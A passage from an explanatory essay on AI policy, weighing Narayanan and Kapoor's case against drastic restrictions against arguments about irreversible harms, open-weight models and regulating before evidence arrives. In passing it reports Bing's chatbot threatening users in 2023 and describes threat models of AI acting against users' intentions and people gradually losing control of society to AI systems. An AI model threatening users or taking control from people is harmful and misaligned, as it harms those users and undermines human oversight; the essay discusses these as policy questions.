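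Their later Knight Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, sets a high bar for drastic restrictions. They argue that an intervention needs more justification if it responds to harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They estimate that restrictions can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, which roughly matches the measured lag of open-weight models. As a precedent, they cite software that automatically searches for security flaws. It has long been far better at this than an unaided person and is freely available, yet it became a core tool for defenders.

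A few months can still be valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, if governments do it well. They also acknowledge that earlier changes in computer security were painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. *AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual effects at first would not make AI an ordinary technology, but says their policy conclusions may be correct anyway.

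Resilience can be harder to achieve than restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a president can restrict a few AI companies by order, while protecting society takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. So calling a measure "adaptation" does not make it feasible. One health ministry can store masks, but getting every hospital in a country to repair its software is closer to a coordination-dependent outcome. Governments would also need to know whether such efforts were working. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measurable indicators of how well a society could cope with advanced AI. For hospitals, one might be how long it takes to restore patient records after a cyberattack.

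### Harms that allow no recovery

Adaptation depends on learning from harm, which is impossible if the first disaster is final. Suppose a disaster that ends civilisation has a 1% chance of happening each year. The chance that it happens within 50 years is

*1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%*

A society can improve its response after each ordinary accident it survives. This disaster allows no second attempt, so only measures that take effect beforehand are useful.

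Bernardi and colleagues recognise that some risks could cause permanent damage if they go unchecked even briefly. One of their examples is people gradually losing control of society to AI systems that make important decisions. They suggest that government agencies remove harmful AI systems from powerful positions, as competition authorities break up monopolies, but this works only while people still have the power to do it. For such a harm, a short delay before the systems spread could be more useful than any plan for responding afterwards.

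Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophe from AI that acts against its users' intentions as speculative, meaning the true risk may be zero and research could help settle the question. They expect companies to test systems in minor roles before giving them major ones, and think many defences against human attackers would also work against AI. Most of the measures they recommend, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help whether or not they are right about the risk.

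The dispute is sharper over open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that encouraging their release could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but recommend doing so cautiously for now while preparing to change course. Nobody can withdraw a model after publication, however, so this policy fails Collingridge's test that it be easy to correct. A ban on publishing is easier to lift, although Narayanan and Kapoor warn that treating AI as an exceptional technology could permanently expand what governments may control. The case for withholding a model is therefore strongest when it is the first with a new and very dangerous ability, and weak when anyone can already download an equivalent.

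### The cost of waiting for evidence

Many politicians want to see proof of harm before they regulate. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and said that regulation must rest on evidence and science. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that waiting can prevent the evidence from appearing, because the companies that hold it have little reason to publish it. After its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft changed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, because a written warning can help the other side in court.

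A record without disasters can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart on the tenth. Tobacco companies exploited the demand for proof. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company delay regulation, later called this demand "a formula for inaction and delay".

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it, such as by requiring them to register large models, assess risks or report incidents. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, because a mistaken ban may destroy something useful. But it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since they produce the missing evidence and a mistaken one mostly creates unnecessary paperwork. Process rules still burden companies, particularly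 small ones, and a regulator without technical staff may learn little from the reports.

Casper and colleagues list Narayanan and Kapoor among those who resist acting on speculative risks. But Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to require transparency and reports of harm, so the two sides agree about much of what to do first. Newsom's decisions fit the distinction, since a year after vetoing SB 1047 he signed SB 53, which consists mostly of process rules such as incident reporting. Legislators will have better grounds for stricter rules if the reports reveal dangerous failures, and developers will have a better case against such rules if the reports reveal few and somebody has checked that they are complete.
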